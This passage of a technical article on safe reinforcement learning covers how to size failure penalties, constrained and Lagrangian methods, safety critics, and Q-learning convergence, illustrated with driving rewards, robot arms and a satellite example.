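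The first test of the rule used a small grid world with a goal, a wall and a patch of lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. Results were averaged over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each. Fixed rewards for entering the lava ranged from −5 to 0. The most negative slowed learning, and the mildest produced agents that ended up in the lava. The learned penalty balanced fast learning against safety well. As actions became more random, the penalty grew and the agent took longer, safer routes, but the failure rate still rose because the agent started right beside the lava.

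The harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, in which a robot had to reach a goal without touching any hazard. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that a collision ended the run with a reward of −1. They compared three established algorithms with a version of one of them that used the learned penalty:

- TRPO, a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small, had only the reward of −1 to discourage collisions.
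- TRPO-Lagrangian added a limit on collisions and adjusted a penalty to enforce it.
- CPO, the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, enforced the limit at each update.

Over 10 runs, all three earned high returns but kept crashing, even though the limit for both constrained algorithms was zero. TRPO with the learned penalty crashed far less often. It earned less reward, partly because the task rewarded movement towards the goal and the safer routes led around the hazards. In a simpler task with one large hazard, random actions made little difference to the failure rate of TRPO with the learned penalty.

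These results show that −1 was too small a penalty for this task. They are weaker evidence for the rule for choosing a better one, because the main comparison didn't include TRPO with a larger penalty set by hand. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent is very risk-averse and treats all failures as equally bad. They suggest scaling the penalty so that breaking a vase is penalized less than hitting a baby. But the guarantee doesn't apply below the full Minmax penalty, and the designer again has to choose how large each penalty should be.

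### Ruling out only the riskier actions

Thomas and colleagues sketch a less extreme aim in an appendix. The agent should avoid any action that leaves it with a probability of at least p of eventually failing, even if it acts as well as possible afterwards. They also assume that after such an action, the system fails within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does. As in their deterministic bound, the agent incurs a penalty of C at every step from the failure onwards.

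Consider what a larger C does to each kind of action. A forbidden action leads to failure with probability at least q, at most H steps away, so the penalty lowers its value by at least qγ^H · C/(1 − γ). A permitted action can also lead to failure, with a probability of up to p, and in the worst case that failure comes at once. The penalty may then lower its value by as much as p · C/(1 − γ). Raising C is certain to favour the permitted action only if

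qγ^H > p

When this holds, a finite penalty is enough, and the main requirement is

C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min] / (qγ^H − p)

(A further inequality is weaker in all the examples below.) With p = 0 and q = 1, this reduces to the deterministic bound.

The appendix also states that q can never exceed p. The reason is that an action with a risk of exactly p can't fail within H steps more often than it fails overall. But if q is at most p, then qγ^H is below p and the condition can never hold. The contradiction goes away if there is a gap between the two kinds of action, with permitted actions well below the forbidden ones in risk. Deterministic systems have the widest possible gap, because the risk after any action is either 0 or 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the required penalties are:

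| Highest risk of a permitted action | Lowest risk of a forbidden action within 10 steps | Penalty at every later step must exceed | Penalty paid once must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.24 | 124 |
| 1% | 2% | 121 | 12,100 |
| 1% | 1.1% | no finite value | no finite value |

A penalty can therefore easily separate reckless actions from ordinary ones, but it is poor at separating a risk of 2% from one of 1%. In the last row, the discount over ten steps cancels the small difference in risk. Real systems often have actions at every level of risk, with no clear gap between reckless and ordinary ones. Thomas and colleagues left experiments on random systems for later work.

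### Why a penalty can't hold risk at a chosen level

The other approach is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the designer sets the acceptable amount of failure and an algorithm works out the penalty. Massiani and colleagues show with a very small example that even the right fixed penalty generally doesn't lead to the same policy.

An agent starts in a safe state with a discount factor of 0.1. It can stay there and earn nothing, or move to the failure state, which earns 1 a step later and incurs a penalty P a step after that. If it moves with probability θ, its expected return before the penalty is 0.1θ. Its discounted risk, which counts a failure one step away as 0.1, is also 0.1θ. The designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01, so the best permitted policy moves with probability 0.1. (This treats the decision as a single choice. If the agent chooses again at every step, the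 answer is about 0.091.)

With the penalty in the reward and no limit, the agent maximises 0.1θ(1 − 0.1P):

- If P is below 10, the best policy always fails, which is ten times the permitted risk.
- If P is above 10, the best policy never fails and never earns anything.
- If P is exactly 10, every policy scores 0. The one the designer wants is among them, but any θ above 0.1 breaks the limit and any θ below it earns less than it could.

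Mathematicians call this strong duality. It guarantees that for some penalty the right policy is among the best ones, but a learning algorithm may return another policy with the same score. This can happen because, with a risk limit above zero, the best policy generally has to choose randomly between a safe action and a risky one in the right proportion, whereas without a limit there is always a best policy that picks one fixed action in each state. An agent that maximises a penalised reward mixes two actions only if they are equally good, and then the proportion doesn't affect its score.

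The problem disappears when the limit is zero, because the best policy never leaves the safe set and doesn't need to randomise. This is why a large enough penalty works in the deterministic case.

### Penalties that change during training

Many algorithms for constrained problems adjust the penalty as they go. They maximise

expected return − λ · (expected cost − limit)

where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the current policy's cost and updates λ:

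new λ = λ + step size × (measured cost − limit), or 0 if that is negative

Suppose the limit is 0.1 crashes per run and the step size is 10. A policy that crashes in 30% of its runs raises λ by 2. If the rate then drops to 5%, λ falls by 0.5. The penalty for a crash keeps rising while the crash rate is above the limit and falls while it is below.

In the two-state example, λ would move back and forth around 10. An agent that responded fully to each change would alternate between always failing and never failing. Its average risk over training could settle at the limit, but the last policy, if deployed, would still be one of these two policies, and neither is the right one.

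The average can be useful in proofs. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. They treat the problem as a game in which one side looks for the best policy and the other penalizes violations as heavily as it can. The penalty side uses a "no-regret" method, which over many rounds does about as well as the best fixed choice would have. They prove that the result is approximately optimal if the method for learning from the data is too.

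Another practical problem is that the multiplier reacts only after the policy has become unsafe, and it may be too high by the time the policy has recovered. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) designed the CSPO algorithm to counter this delay. It adds a correction to each policy update based on the distance to the limit, which compensates for the multiplier's late changes and reduces the oscillation. On navigation and locomotion tasks, CSPO returned to safety faster than leading methods that use multipliers or fixed penalties, and it earned more reward within the limits.

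If the limit is zero, λ can never fall under the update above, because measured cost can't be negative. Every crash during training raises it permanently, even when the agent crashed only because it was exploring. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, report that multiplier methods under such strict limits tend to end up either unsafe or too cautious to complete the task, depending on how they are tuned. The usual workaround is to allow some cost, and a typical limit in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, is 25. Wagner et al. argue that no positive limit describes what the designer wants if each unit of cost is a catastrophe.

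CPO doesn't rely on a slowly changing multiplier, but it can get stuck. When no small update would bring the policy within the cost limit, CPO makes the update that lowers the cost fastest, regardless of the reward. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, one action at a first decision leads to a second decision, where one choice earns the reward and the other incurs a cost. An untrained agent sometimes makes the wrong choice there, so the fastest way to reduce the cost includes avoiding the second decision, even though the agent could have learned to make it correctly. If the agent initially reaches the second decision half the time, CPO never increases how often it does so, and the agent never earns more than half the reward available to a perfectly safe policy.

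At each update, their own method computes the largest cost reduction that a small policy change could achieve, requires only a fixed fraction of it, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. They prove that for any fraction below 1, an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost and then to the highest reward among policies with that cost. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions, including those with random outcomes. For the version that trains neural networks, they prove only that sufficiently small steps improve the policy under certain conditions.

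The order of priorities is the same as with the Minmax penalty. If a delivery robot faces some unavoidable risk on the road and none at home, an algorithm that puts minimizing risk first will keep it at home. If that isn't acceptable, the designer has to choose either a risk limit above zero or a penalty that enough reward can outweigh.

### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

Self-driving cars are a useful test of how people set these penalties, because nobody can drive with zero risk and the human crash rate is well known. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined reward functions from published research on learning to drive. They devised eight sanity checks, some of which need only the reward function and some arithmetic.

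One check compares three drives. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Most people would rank them as arriving, staying parked, then crashing. If the returns for the three are A for arriving, S for staying parked and F for crashing, then driving and parking are equally good when the probability of a crash is

(A − S) / (A − F)

For example, if arriving returns 10, parking 0 and crashing −90, driving is better than parking as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. Expressing this threshold as kilometres driven per collision makes different rewards comparable. If crashing returns more than parking, the formula gives a threshold above 1, so no crash rate is high enough to make parking the better choice.

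*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applied this test to the nine rewards that had enough detail. Seven of them gave a higher return for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked. The other two gave driving and parking equal returns at one collision every 1.02 km and one every 0.11 km, respectively.

Human drivers crash far less often than that. The United States has about six million police-reported crashes a year over roughly five trillion kilometres of driving, or about one every 800,000 km. Under the reward in this example, a car that crashed about 8,000 times as often as human drivers would therefore score no worse than a parked one.

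The trained car may crash less often than the break-even rate. Arriving still returns more than crashing, so the agent has an incentive to avoid crashes if it can learn how. The size of the penalty matters when safety and progress conflict, for example when the car has to decide whether to pull out into a small gap in traffic. By the same arithmetic, if each kilometre earns a reward of 1, the collision penalty must be about 800,000 for a car that crashes as often as the average American driver to break even with a parked one. Penalties that large slow learning down, which may be part of the reason researchers choose smaller ones.

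More recent rewards can fail the same test. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If the terms for speed, progress and smoothness are left out and a parked car scores 0, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked until 71% of trips end in a collision with a vehicle, or 62.5% in a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The penalty for leaving the road is also 15, the same as for hitting a pedestrian. Safe-learning methods often add a separate cost signal, which would make the car more careful than these figures suggest, but the reward alone gives very little weight to a person's life.

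*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) compared a driving reward that includes a measure of risk with two reduced versions of it. In dense simulated traffic, the reduced versions led to collision rates of 61.9% and 62.7%. The rate with the full reward was much lower, but 38.8% of drives still ended in a collision. In lighter traffic, the two reduced versions differed more from each other, with collision rates of 42.5% and 35.5%.

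## Bounded rewards and the convergence of learning

The penalties so far were worked out for an agent that already knows the value of every action. A real agent starts from guesses and improves them with Bellman backups. Exact backups are guaranteed to converge to the right values if every reward lies between −R and R for some finite R, and the discount factor γ is below 1. Large penalties make the first condition harder to meet, and some safety critics are deliberately trained without discounting (γ = 1), which violates the second.

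### Why repeated backups settle

If every reward lies between −R and R, every discounted return lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), which are the returns from receiving −R or R at every step forever.

If two estimates of the Q-function, Q₁ and Q₂, differ by at most D for any state and action, they differ by at most γD after a backup. For an action with reward r and next state s′, the backed-up values are r + γ · max Q₁(s′, a′) and r + γ · max Q₂(s′, a′). The reward cancels when we subtract one from the other, which leaves γ times the difference between the two maxima. That difference is at most D, because changing every number in a list by at most D can't change the largest by more than D. If the next state is random, the difference after the backup is an average of such differences, so the same bound holds.

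This is the contraction property, and it means there can't be two different solutions. A backup leaves a solution unchanged, so two solutions D apart would still be D apart after a backup. But the contraction property requires them to be at most γD apart, and γ is less than 1, so D must be 0. A solution exists because each round of backups changes the estimates by at most γ times as much as the round before, so the estimates converge. Thomas and colleagues use the same argument for their cautious backup, which takes the worst of several predicted next states. The argument still works because if no number in a list moves by more than D, the smallest number doesn't either.

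The size of the rewards hardly affects how long learning takes to converge, as long as it is finite. Starting from estimates of 0 at γ = 0.99, bringing every estimate within 0.01 of its true value takes at most 917 rounds if R = 1 and 1,833 if R = 10,000. Making a penalty ten thousand times as large only doubles the number of rounds, so the harm that large penalties do must have another cause.

### What learning from samples adds

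Exact backups require a model of the system. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan described in 1992, works without one. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the backup:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size, and the bracket is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. With a separate table entry for every state and action, the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 under some further conditions:

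- The agent tries every action in every state again and again, without end.
- For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both.
- The noise in the targets is bounded, or at least has limited variance. Bounded rewards take care of this.

*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) needs only one outside result. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contains a more recent proof, whose central step shows that the noise in a bounded process averages out. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives a version written in the proof language Lean 4 and checked line by line by a computer.

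The rule for step sizes matters most when failures are rare and heavily penalized. Suppose an action occasionally leads to a crash with a penalty of 10,000. After a million visits, one crash still moves the estimate by about 1,000 if the step size α stays at 0.1, but only by about 0.01 if α is 1/n. A deterministic system has no noise to average out, so even a step size of 1 works.

The requirement to keep trying everything indefinitely is a problem for safety because, taken literally, it means the agent must never stop crashing. In a simulator, crashes only use computing time, but nobody would allow this on a real robot.

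None of this holds for neural networks in general, because changing one estimate also changes others. Suppose a network has a single weight w and estimates the values of two states as w and 2w. Every reward is 0, so the correct w is 0. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself. At γ = 0.99, the target for the first state is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is further from 0 than the current estimate, so the update moves w away from 0. Unless the agent updates the second state about 25 times as often as the first, w grows without limit, even though the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Zhang's proofs cover one kind of approximation, a weighted sum of features that estimates the value of a fixed policy, but the deep networks in most safety experiments have no such guarantee.

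### Infinite penalties and barriers

If failure is never acceptable, an infinite penalty seems the obvious choice. But then every irrecoverable state has a value of −∞, and the difference between two such values is undefined, so the contraction argument can't start. The agent also loses the ability to compare risks. If every available action has some chance of failure, every action has an expected return of −∞, whether the chance is one in two or one in a million. (A penalty that grows the later the failure occurs has no upper limit either; the next section takes it up.)

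Infinity can also slip in through a formula. Designers often want a penalty that rises as a robot approaches an obstacle, and 1/d, where d is the distance, does that. At contact, d is 0 and the penalty is infinite. Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, avoid this by using

−β/(d + ε)

for each sampled point on a robot's tool that is closer to an obstacle than a chosen margin. The small constant ε limits the penalty to β/ε per point. With β = 1 and distances in metres, the limit is 100 for ε = 0.01 and 1,000 for ε = 0.001, so choosing ε amounts to choosing the size of the penalty at contact. The formula also needs a distance that never goes negative. If d is a safety margin that turns negative inside the obstacle, the penalty becomes infinite at a depth of ε and turns into a reward beyond it.

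Even with the limit, the penalty is very steep near contact. At ε = 0.001, it halves from 1,000 to 500 within the first millimetre, whereas a millimetre changes it by only 0.1 at 10 cm. Small measurement errors there therefore cause large errors in the reward, and Haque and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for sensor noise. They tested it in simulation, where a robot arm had to push a moving cube or lift a moving bar off a conveyor. Adding the distance rewards to an otherwise identical method lowered collisions from 12% to 5% of runs with the cube and from 7% to 1% with the bar. Those rewards also included a bonus for moving away from obstacles, so the barrier may not account for all of the improvement.

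A distance term can be useful without being steep. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars it couldn't observe. Within 8 cm of a pillar, the distance term was ((0.08 − d)/0.08)², where d is the distance to the pillar in metres, so it rose smoothly from 0 at 8 cm to 1 at contact. Policies trained with this term stayed 48 mm clear of the pillars on average, compared with 10 mm for policies trained without it. When Hao widened the pillars from a radius of 3 cm to 5.5 cm, all 30 policies trained with the term still succeeded at least half the time.

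Hao also tried a larger collision penalty instead of the distance term. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 10 per step reduced collisions with the original pillars from 6.5% to 1%, but it increased the clearance only to 17 mm, and just 2 of 10 policies passed the same test with the wider pillars. A collision penalty is the same whether the agent passes a pillar at 1 mm or at 5 cm, so the agent has no reason to leave room for a wider one. The distance term gives it a reason, but makes the path about 19% longer.

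### When the discount factor is 1

With γ = 1, the contraction proof shows only that two estimates D apart are still at most D apart after a backup, so they may never get closer. If a system runs forever with rewards of 0, the Bellman equation only requires each state's value to equal that of the best state it leads to. This holds if every value is 0 or if every value is 7, so the equation has more than one solution.

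The problem goes away if every run must end. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a short routine, such as driving to the next intersection, finishes without breaking a safety rule. The backup is undiscounted, but after k rounds two estimates differ by at most their original difference times the probability that the routine is still running after k steps. If the routine always ends within N steps, N rounds give the exact probability. However, this estimate covers only the time until the routine ends, whereas a safety policy has to avoid failure forever.

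For problems without an end, the usual remedy is to restore the discount. *λ-Reachability* (2026) does this for critics that track the smallest safety margin, which a later section covers, while *Contract2Reach* (2026) obtains a contraction by dividing the problem into discrete pieces.

### A safety critic with only two values

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, object that a discount makes a safety critic less accurate, so that users have to add cautious thresholds. Their critic does without one. It gives each action a value b of 0 if the system can still avoid failure for ever afterwards, and 1 if it can't. For a deterministic system with finitely many actions, the backup is

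b(s, a) = 1 if s is in the failure set; otherwise the smallest b(s′, a′) over all next actions a′

An action is therefore unsafe if the system has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. The correct values for safe and unsafe actions are always 1 apart, no matter how far away the failure is, so a network's estimate can be off by almost 0.5 and still classify an action correctly.

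This backup is not a contraction, and it usually has several solutions. One is b = 1 everywhere. If the critic rates every action as unsafe, every backup confirms it. Castellano and colleagues call this solution spurious. They prove that every other solution marks a set of states with two properties:

- From any state in the set, the system can stay in the set for ever without failing.
- From a state outside the set, the system can't get in (leaving aside states that have already failed).

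The proof follows from the backup. If an action has the value 0, the next state must also have an action with the value 0, and so on forever. If a state outside the set had an action leading into the set, the backup would give that action the value 0, so the state would already be in the set.

Suppose a robot has two rooms and a one-way door from room A to room B. Each room has a hole in the floor that the robot can always avoid, so both rooms are safe. One solution marks both rooms as safe. Another marks only room A and treats the door as dangerous. Marking only room B is not a solution, because the robot can walk into it from room A. Castellano and colleagues call these sets of marked states maximal. Such a set never includes an irrecoverable state, but the second solution shows that it can leave out half of the safe ones.

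The critic's two kinds of mistake also differ in how long they last during learning. If the critic wrongly rates an irrecoverable state as safe, and that state is five steps from failure, six rounds of exact backups correct the mistake, because by then the failure label has reached the state. If the critic wrongly rates a safe state as unsafe, the mistake can last forever if the critic also rates every state reachable from it as unsafe. With a table and exact backups, starting with b = 0 everywhere prevents this.

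Castellano and colleagues train a neural network, so they need another way to avoid the spurious solution. They give it a set of state-action pairs that they already know to be safe. The network is a classifier, and training repeats these steps:

1. The agent runs for ten episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network rates as safe.
2. The backup assigns a label to every recorded transition, and those with a label of at least 0.5 join the training data as unsafe examples.
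3. The network trains until it classifies all the known-safe and unsafe examples correctly.
4. The backup assigns the labels again, since the network has changed, and training continues until they agree.

The known-safe examples also narrow down the other solutions. In any exact solution, a state that can reach a safe state without failing must itself be safe. Examples near a pendulum's upright position therefore require every state from which the pendulum can return there without failing to be rated safe. But the algorithm doesn't fully enforce this. Its only safe examples are the ones it started with, so the consistency check catches actions wrongly rated as safe but can miss actions wrongly rated as unsafe.

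Castellano and colleagues tested the binary critic on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with five possible torques. They compared it with an established discounted critic based on the distance to failure, with γ = 0.9999. Over five training runs each, the binary critic led to significantly fewer failures during training. Afterwards, its policy was almost perfectly safe while choosing freely among many actions. The discounted critic reached full safety only with strict thresholds, which left far fewer actions to choose from. The states that the binary critic rated as safe lay inside the true safe set, which was computed separately. However, a pendulum has only two state variables, and naming some safe states in advance is easy for it but may be much harder for a car in traffic.

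### The numerical cost of a large penalty

Some of the penalties calculated earlier ran into the thousands. Any finite penalty satisfies the convergence conditions, but large penalties make it harder for an agent to learn from samples.

Suppose an action leads to a crash one time in 1,000 and the penalty is 10,000. The crash risk lowers the action's value by 10. A batch of 256 samples of this action has a 77% chance of containing no crash, in which case the estimated loss is 0. With one crash in the batch, the estimate is 39. The agent needs about 100,000 samples to estimate the loss with a typical error of 1. With a penalty of 100, it would need about 10 samples for the same error, because the number of samples grows with the square of the penalty.

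Neural networks make this worse because they usually learn by minimising the squared error, which makes each sample's influence on the weights proportional to its error. A crash with an error of 10,000 has as much influence as 10,000 ordinary samples with an error of 1, and it also changes the estimates for unrelated states. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that large rewards can dominate the learning of a shared value function. *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recorded a huge spike in the TD error as a controlled system approached unstable states. A target network (a slowly updated copy that supplies the learning targets) smoothed out short-term fluctuations but didn't remove the spike. The next version scaled down the costs and used the Huber loss, which limits the influence of any one error.

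Such limits can remove the penalty along with the instability. In the example above, suppose the Huber loss caps the pull of each error at 1. The one crash in 1,000 then pulls the estimate down with a force of 1, and the 999 safe samples pull it back towards 0. The estimate settles at about −0.001, although the correct value is −10. Training is stable, but the learned value makes the action look almost harmless.

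Even a single-digit penalty can make training unstable. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models to answer a question only if their confidence in being right was at least p. A correct answer earned 1, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer earned −p/(1 − p). That penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1, but training went no higher than p = 0.9, where the penalty is 9. Even so, the rate at which the model declined to answer fluctuated sharply during training. Multiplying all three rewards by 1 − p keeps them between −1 and 1 without changing when answering has the higher expected reward, but with the scaled rewards the model did not learn to distinguish between values of p. He and colleagues settled on shifting gradually from the original rewards to the scaled ones. Final test scores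 were broadly similar for all the versions, so the instability affected the training process more than the result.

Large values can also hide small differences between actions. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added 100 to every reward in tasks that never end. This can't change which policy is best, but at γ = 0.99 it adds 10,000 to every value. On a simulated running robot, four standard algorithms lost between 55% and 96% of their advantage over random actions. On a humanoid, three of the four ended up worse than random. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, which makes values about ten times as large, also hurt performance in most cases. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward removed the sensitivity to the added 100. This subtraction would do little for a rare penalty, since a penalty of 10,000 for a crash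 that happens once in a million steps changes the average by 0.01.

The same study also has contrary evidence. Wan and colleagues raised the penalty for a fall from 1 to 100 and measured the reward excluding the penalty. For a humanoid trained with SAC, falls dropped from 215 to 2 per 10,000 steps and the reward stayed the same. A four-legged robot did worse with three of the four algorithms, but many of the other results were unchanged or better. The penalty's size matters relative to the returns the network already has to represent, and 100 isn't large in these tasks. The humanoid earned nearly 8 per step, which adds up to a return of almost 800 at γ = 0.99.

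A penalty can also stop the agent from finding the reward. An untrained agent runs into danger often and reaches its goal rarely, so it may learn to avoid moving before it learns where to go. Ascari and colleagues tried six penalties between 0.1 and 1 in a simulated city where reaching the goal earned 1. On the larger map, all six gave a final return of 0, with about 140 violations during training. A safe detour existed, so reaching the goal was still the best policy under every penalty. An algorithm that adjusted its penalty during training did learn to reach the goal at some settings, but with around 800 violations. On the smaller map, all six penalties worked.

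*RLVP* (2026) calls this outcome the inaction trap and advises against letting a penalty become the main learning signal. *Trajectory First* (2025) reports the same behaviour in a robot that had to press a button. When the collision penalty was increased steeply, the robot never touched the button. With a second method, which first searched for whole movements that worked and started training from them, the robot still pressed the button under the same penalty.

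## Making the values mark the safe set correctly

Convergence only means that the agent learns the correct values for the reward it was given. A safety filter also needs a single threshold on those values to separate safe states from all others.

A value function is consistent with the safe set if, for some threshold α, every safe state has a value of at least α and every other state has a value below α. The lowest value in the safe set must therefore exceed the highest value outside it, and the usable thresholds lie between the two.

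The best policy can be safe even when its values aren't consistent. Suppose a safe state is worth −5, and the only way out of the safe set from there leads to a state worth −10. Elsewhere, an irrecoverable state is worth −2, but the safe states next to it are worth 0. The agent never leaves the safe set because it compares only the actions available in its current state. But a filter that uses a single value threshold can't accept the safe state at −5 without also accepting the irrecoverable state at −2.

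Massiani and colleagues find their penalty threshold using a condition that guarantees consistency in continuous time. In discrete time, the condition also includes the reward for the step that crosses the border, so the penalty may need to be somewhat larger for the values alone to separate the states.

### A penalty and nothing else

The simplest safety reward is 0 everywhere except for a penalty p on entering the failure set. Safe states then have value exactly 0, and an irrecoverable state with time to failure T has value −pγ^T. The threshold α = 0 therefore separates the two for any positive penalty, and the designer doesn't need to know where the safe set lies.

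Learning errors can still make irrecoverable states look safe when failure is far off, and the discount factor determines how far. Suppose p is 1 and the learned values can be off by 0.01 in either direction. They are then certain to rank two states correctly only if the true values differ by more than 0.02. This limits T to 7 steps at γ = 0.6, 37 steps at γ = 0.9 and 389 steps at γ = 0.99. As failure gets closer, the value becomes more negative and the filter detects the danger, but too late to avoid it.

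Setting the penalty p to 100 makes the gap a hundred times as wide, but it also widens the range of values the network has to fit by the same factor. The network's errors tend to grow with that range, which reduces the benefit of the larger penalty. Raising γ does help, though going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about ten times as many rounds of backups. Raising the threshold can't make the filter more cautious, because all safe states have the same value and any threshold above 0 rejects them all.

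### What task rewards do to the threshold

Massiani and colleagues measured how other rewards change this, using a simplified satellite. The state is the satellite's distance from the planet and its speed towards or away from the planet. A thruster pushes it inwards or outwards with a force u between −1 and 1. The satellite fails if the distance drops to 1, where it crashes, or reaches 15, where it loses radio contact. The task is to settle at a distance of 10, where gravity and the outward pull of the orbit cancel. They used a 401 by 301 grid of states, one-second steps and a discount factor of 0.6, and computed the values by brute force, so learning errors did not affect the results.

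| Reward apart from the penalty | Penalty used | Usable thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (any positive number works) | −0.0054 to 0 |
| 1 for resting at distance 10 | 1 (any positive number works) | −0.0054 to 0 |
| 1 for being within 1 of distance 10, at any speed | 111 | −0.004 to 0 |
| −1 for speeds of 2 or more, and −u² for thrust | 136 | −4.54 to −4.53 |

The reward for resting at the target does no harm, because a satellite that is bound to fail can never collect it. The third reward is the same except that it ignores speed, so a satellite racing outwards through the target zone earns 1 per step on its way out of radio range. The penalty comes after these rewards and counts for much less, so it has to be 111 to cancel them. With a penalty of 1, some irrecoverable states were worth more than some safe ones. The threshold of 0 still works once the penalty is large enough, because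 a safe satellite never receives a negative reward.

Penalties inside the safe set move the threshold. A satellite that is heading for the edge but can still stop is penalized for its speed and for the thrust it uses to slow down. At γ = 0.6 those penalties can add up to almost 5, and the worst safe state has a value of about −4.53. The threshold has to be just below that value, which the designer can't know without solving the problem first. A threshold of 0 would accept only some of the safe states, and the satellite might not be able to remain among them.

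The robot on the shelf has the same problem. Every position short of the far end has a negative value, because the robot is still penalized for the drive there. A threshold of 0 would therefore mark the whole shelf except its far end as unsafe.

The usable ranges in the last two rows are narrow partly because 111 and 136 are about the smallest penalties that work. A larger penalty lowers the bottom of the range, but at γ = 0.6 the penalty has to be much larger to widen the range much.

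Massiani and colleagues show that adding positive rewards inside the safe set and negative rewards outside it does not harm safety. These additions cannot raise the penalty needed, and they may lower it. If the designer uses only such rewards, any positive penalty is enough and 0 remains a usable threshold, although the agent may do the task less well.

A rough estimate of the safe set can be enough to follow the rule. A designer can put bonuses on states known to be safe, or penalties on states known to be hopeless. For the satellite, giving the bonus only at low speeds would remove most of the problem.

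### A penalty that grows with time

Sue and colleagues wanted a gap at the border that discounting can't close. Their safety reward has three parts:

- While the system stays outside the failure set, each step earns a margin reward between 0 and 1. This can be the distance to the failure set divided by the largest possible distance, and with several constraints it uses the smallest distance.
- Entering the failure set at time step t costs 1/(γ^t(1 − γ)).
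- Each step inside the failure set costs 1.

Every safe state has a positive value, since the agent can collect positive rewards from there without ever failing. Now take an irrecoverable state that the system reaches at time t, and suppose it enters the failure set k steps later. The margin rewards before that are worth at most

1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1) = (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

The penalty is due at time t + k, but from the current state it is discounted by γ^k, so it is worth

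γ^k · 1/(γ^(t+k)(1 − γ)) = 1/(γ^t(1 − γ))

The γ^k cancels, so delaying the failure no longer reduces the penalty. Since 1/γ^t is at least 1, the penalty is always larger than the rewards before it, so the value is negative. Negative rewards inside the failure set lower it further. The threshold of 0 therefore separates safe from irrecoverable states.

The gap is also usually wide. With γ = 0.99 and a discounted average margin of 0.3 per step, a safe state has a value of about 30, and an irrecoverable state at the start of a run has a value of about −70, even if failure is hundreds of steps away. The gap is small only if the margin stays close to 1 almost until the failure.

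The margin reward isn't harmless in the sense of Massiani and colleagues, because irrecoverable states earn it too. A fixed penalty could still outweigh it if the designer knew the longest time to failure. At γ = 0.99, a single penalty of 174 is enough if no failure takes more than 100 steps, and about 15,120 if none takes more than 500. With the growing penalty, the designer doesn't need to know the longest time to failure. When the system fails, the clock has counted at least the number of steps since any earlier state in the run, so the penalty is always large enough.

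Tying the penalty to the clock also has drawbacks. At γ = 0.99, the penalty grows from 100 at the start of a run to 273 after 100 steps, about 15,200 after 500 and 2.3 million after 1,000. Sue and colleagues limit the length of each run to keep the penalty bounded, which the convergence proofs require. But the time limit leaves a gap in the argument. If a run ends before the system fails, the agent has collected only positive rewards. A car three steps from the curb with two steps left in the run therefore has a positive value, unless the learner keeps estimating rewards beyond the limit.

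Time also has to be part of the state, because the same position and speed now have different values at different times. *Enhancing Safety and Performance in Multi-agent Systems and Soft Robots* (Choudhary, 2025), a thesis by one of the co-authors, includes time in its definition of the state. But the inputs listed for two of the experiments are only positions or angles and their speeds.

A network without a clock has to learn some average of the penalties it has seen, and the sign argument no longer holds in general. Suppose most recorded failures happened early in a run, so the network learns a penalty of about 100. An irrecoverable state 100 steps from failure, with a margin near 1 until then, would have a value of about 63 − 37 = 26, and the filter would accept it. If the margin averaged 0.5 instead, the value would be about −5. The guarantee would then depend on the system and the training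 data.

Sue and colleagues also give a lower bound for the value of an irrecoverable state, −(1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is −199 at γ = 0.99. This bound is correct at the start of a run but fails later. If the run ends on entering the failure set, a state one move from failure already has a value of −200 at step 69 and about −15,200 at step 500. If the penalties inside the failure set also count, the bound fails from step 1.

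The values are still negative, so the error doesn't affect the threshold, but it does disrupt the general rise in value from the failure set through the irrecoverable states to the safe ones. Failed states are worth about −100 in their scheme, so late in a run an irrecoverable state can have a far lower value than the failure it leads to. A network that doesn't take time as an input has to fit all of these values at once.

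### Tests on a car and a soft robot

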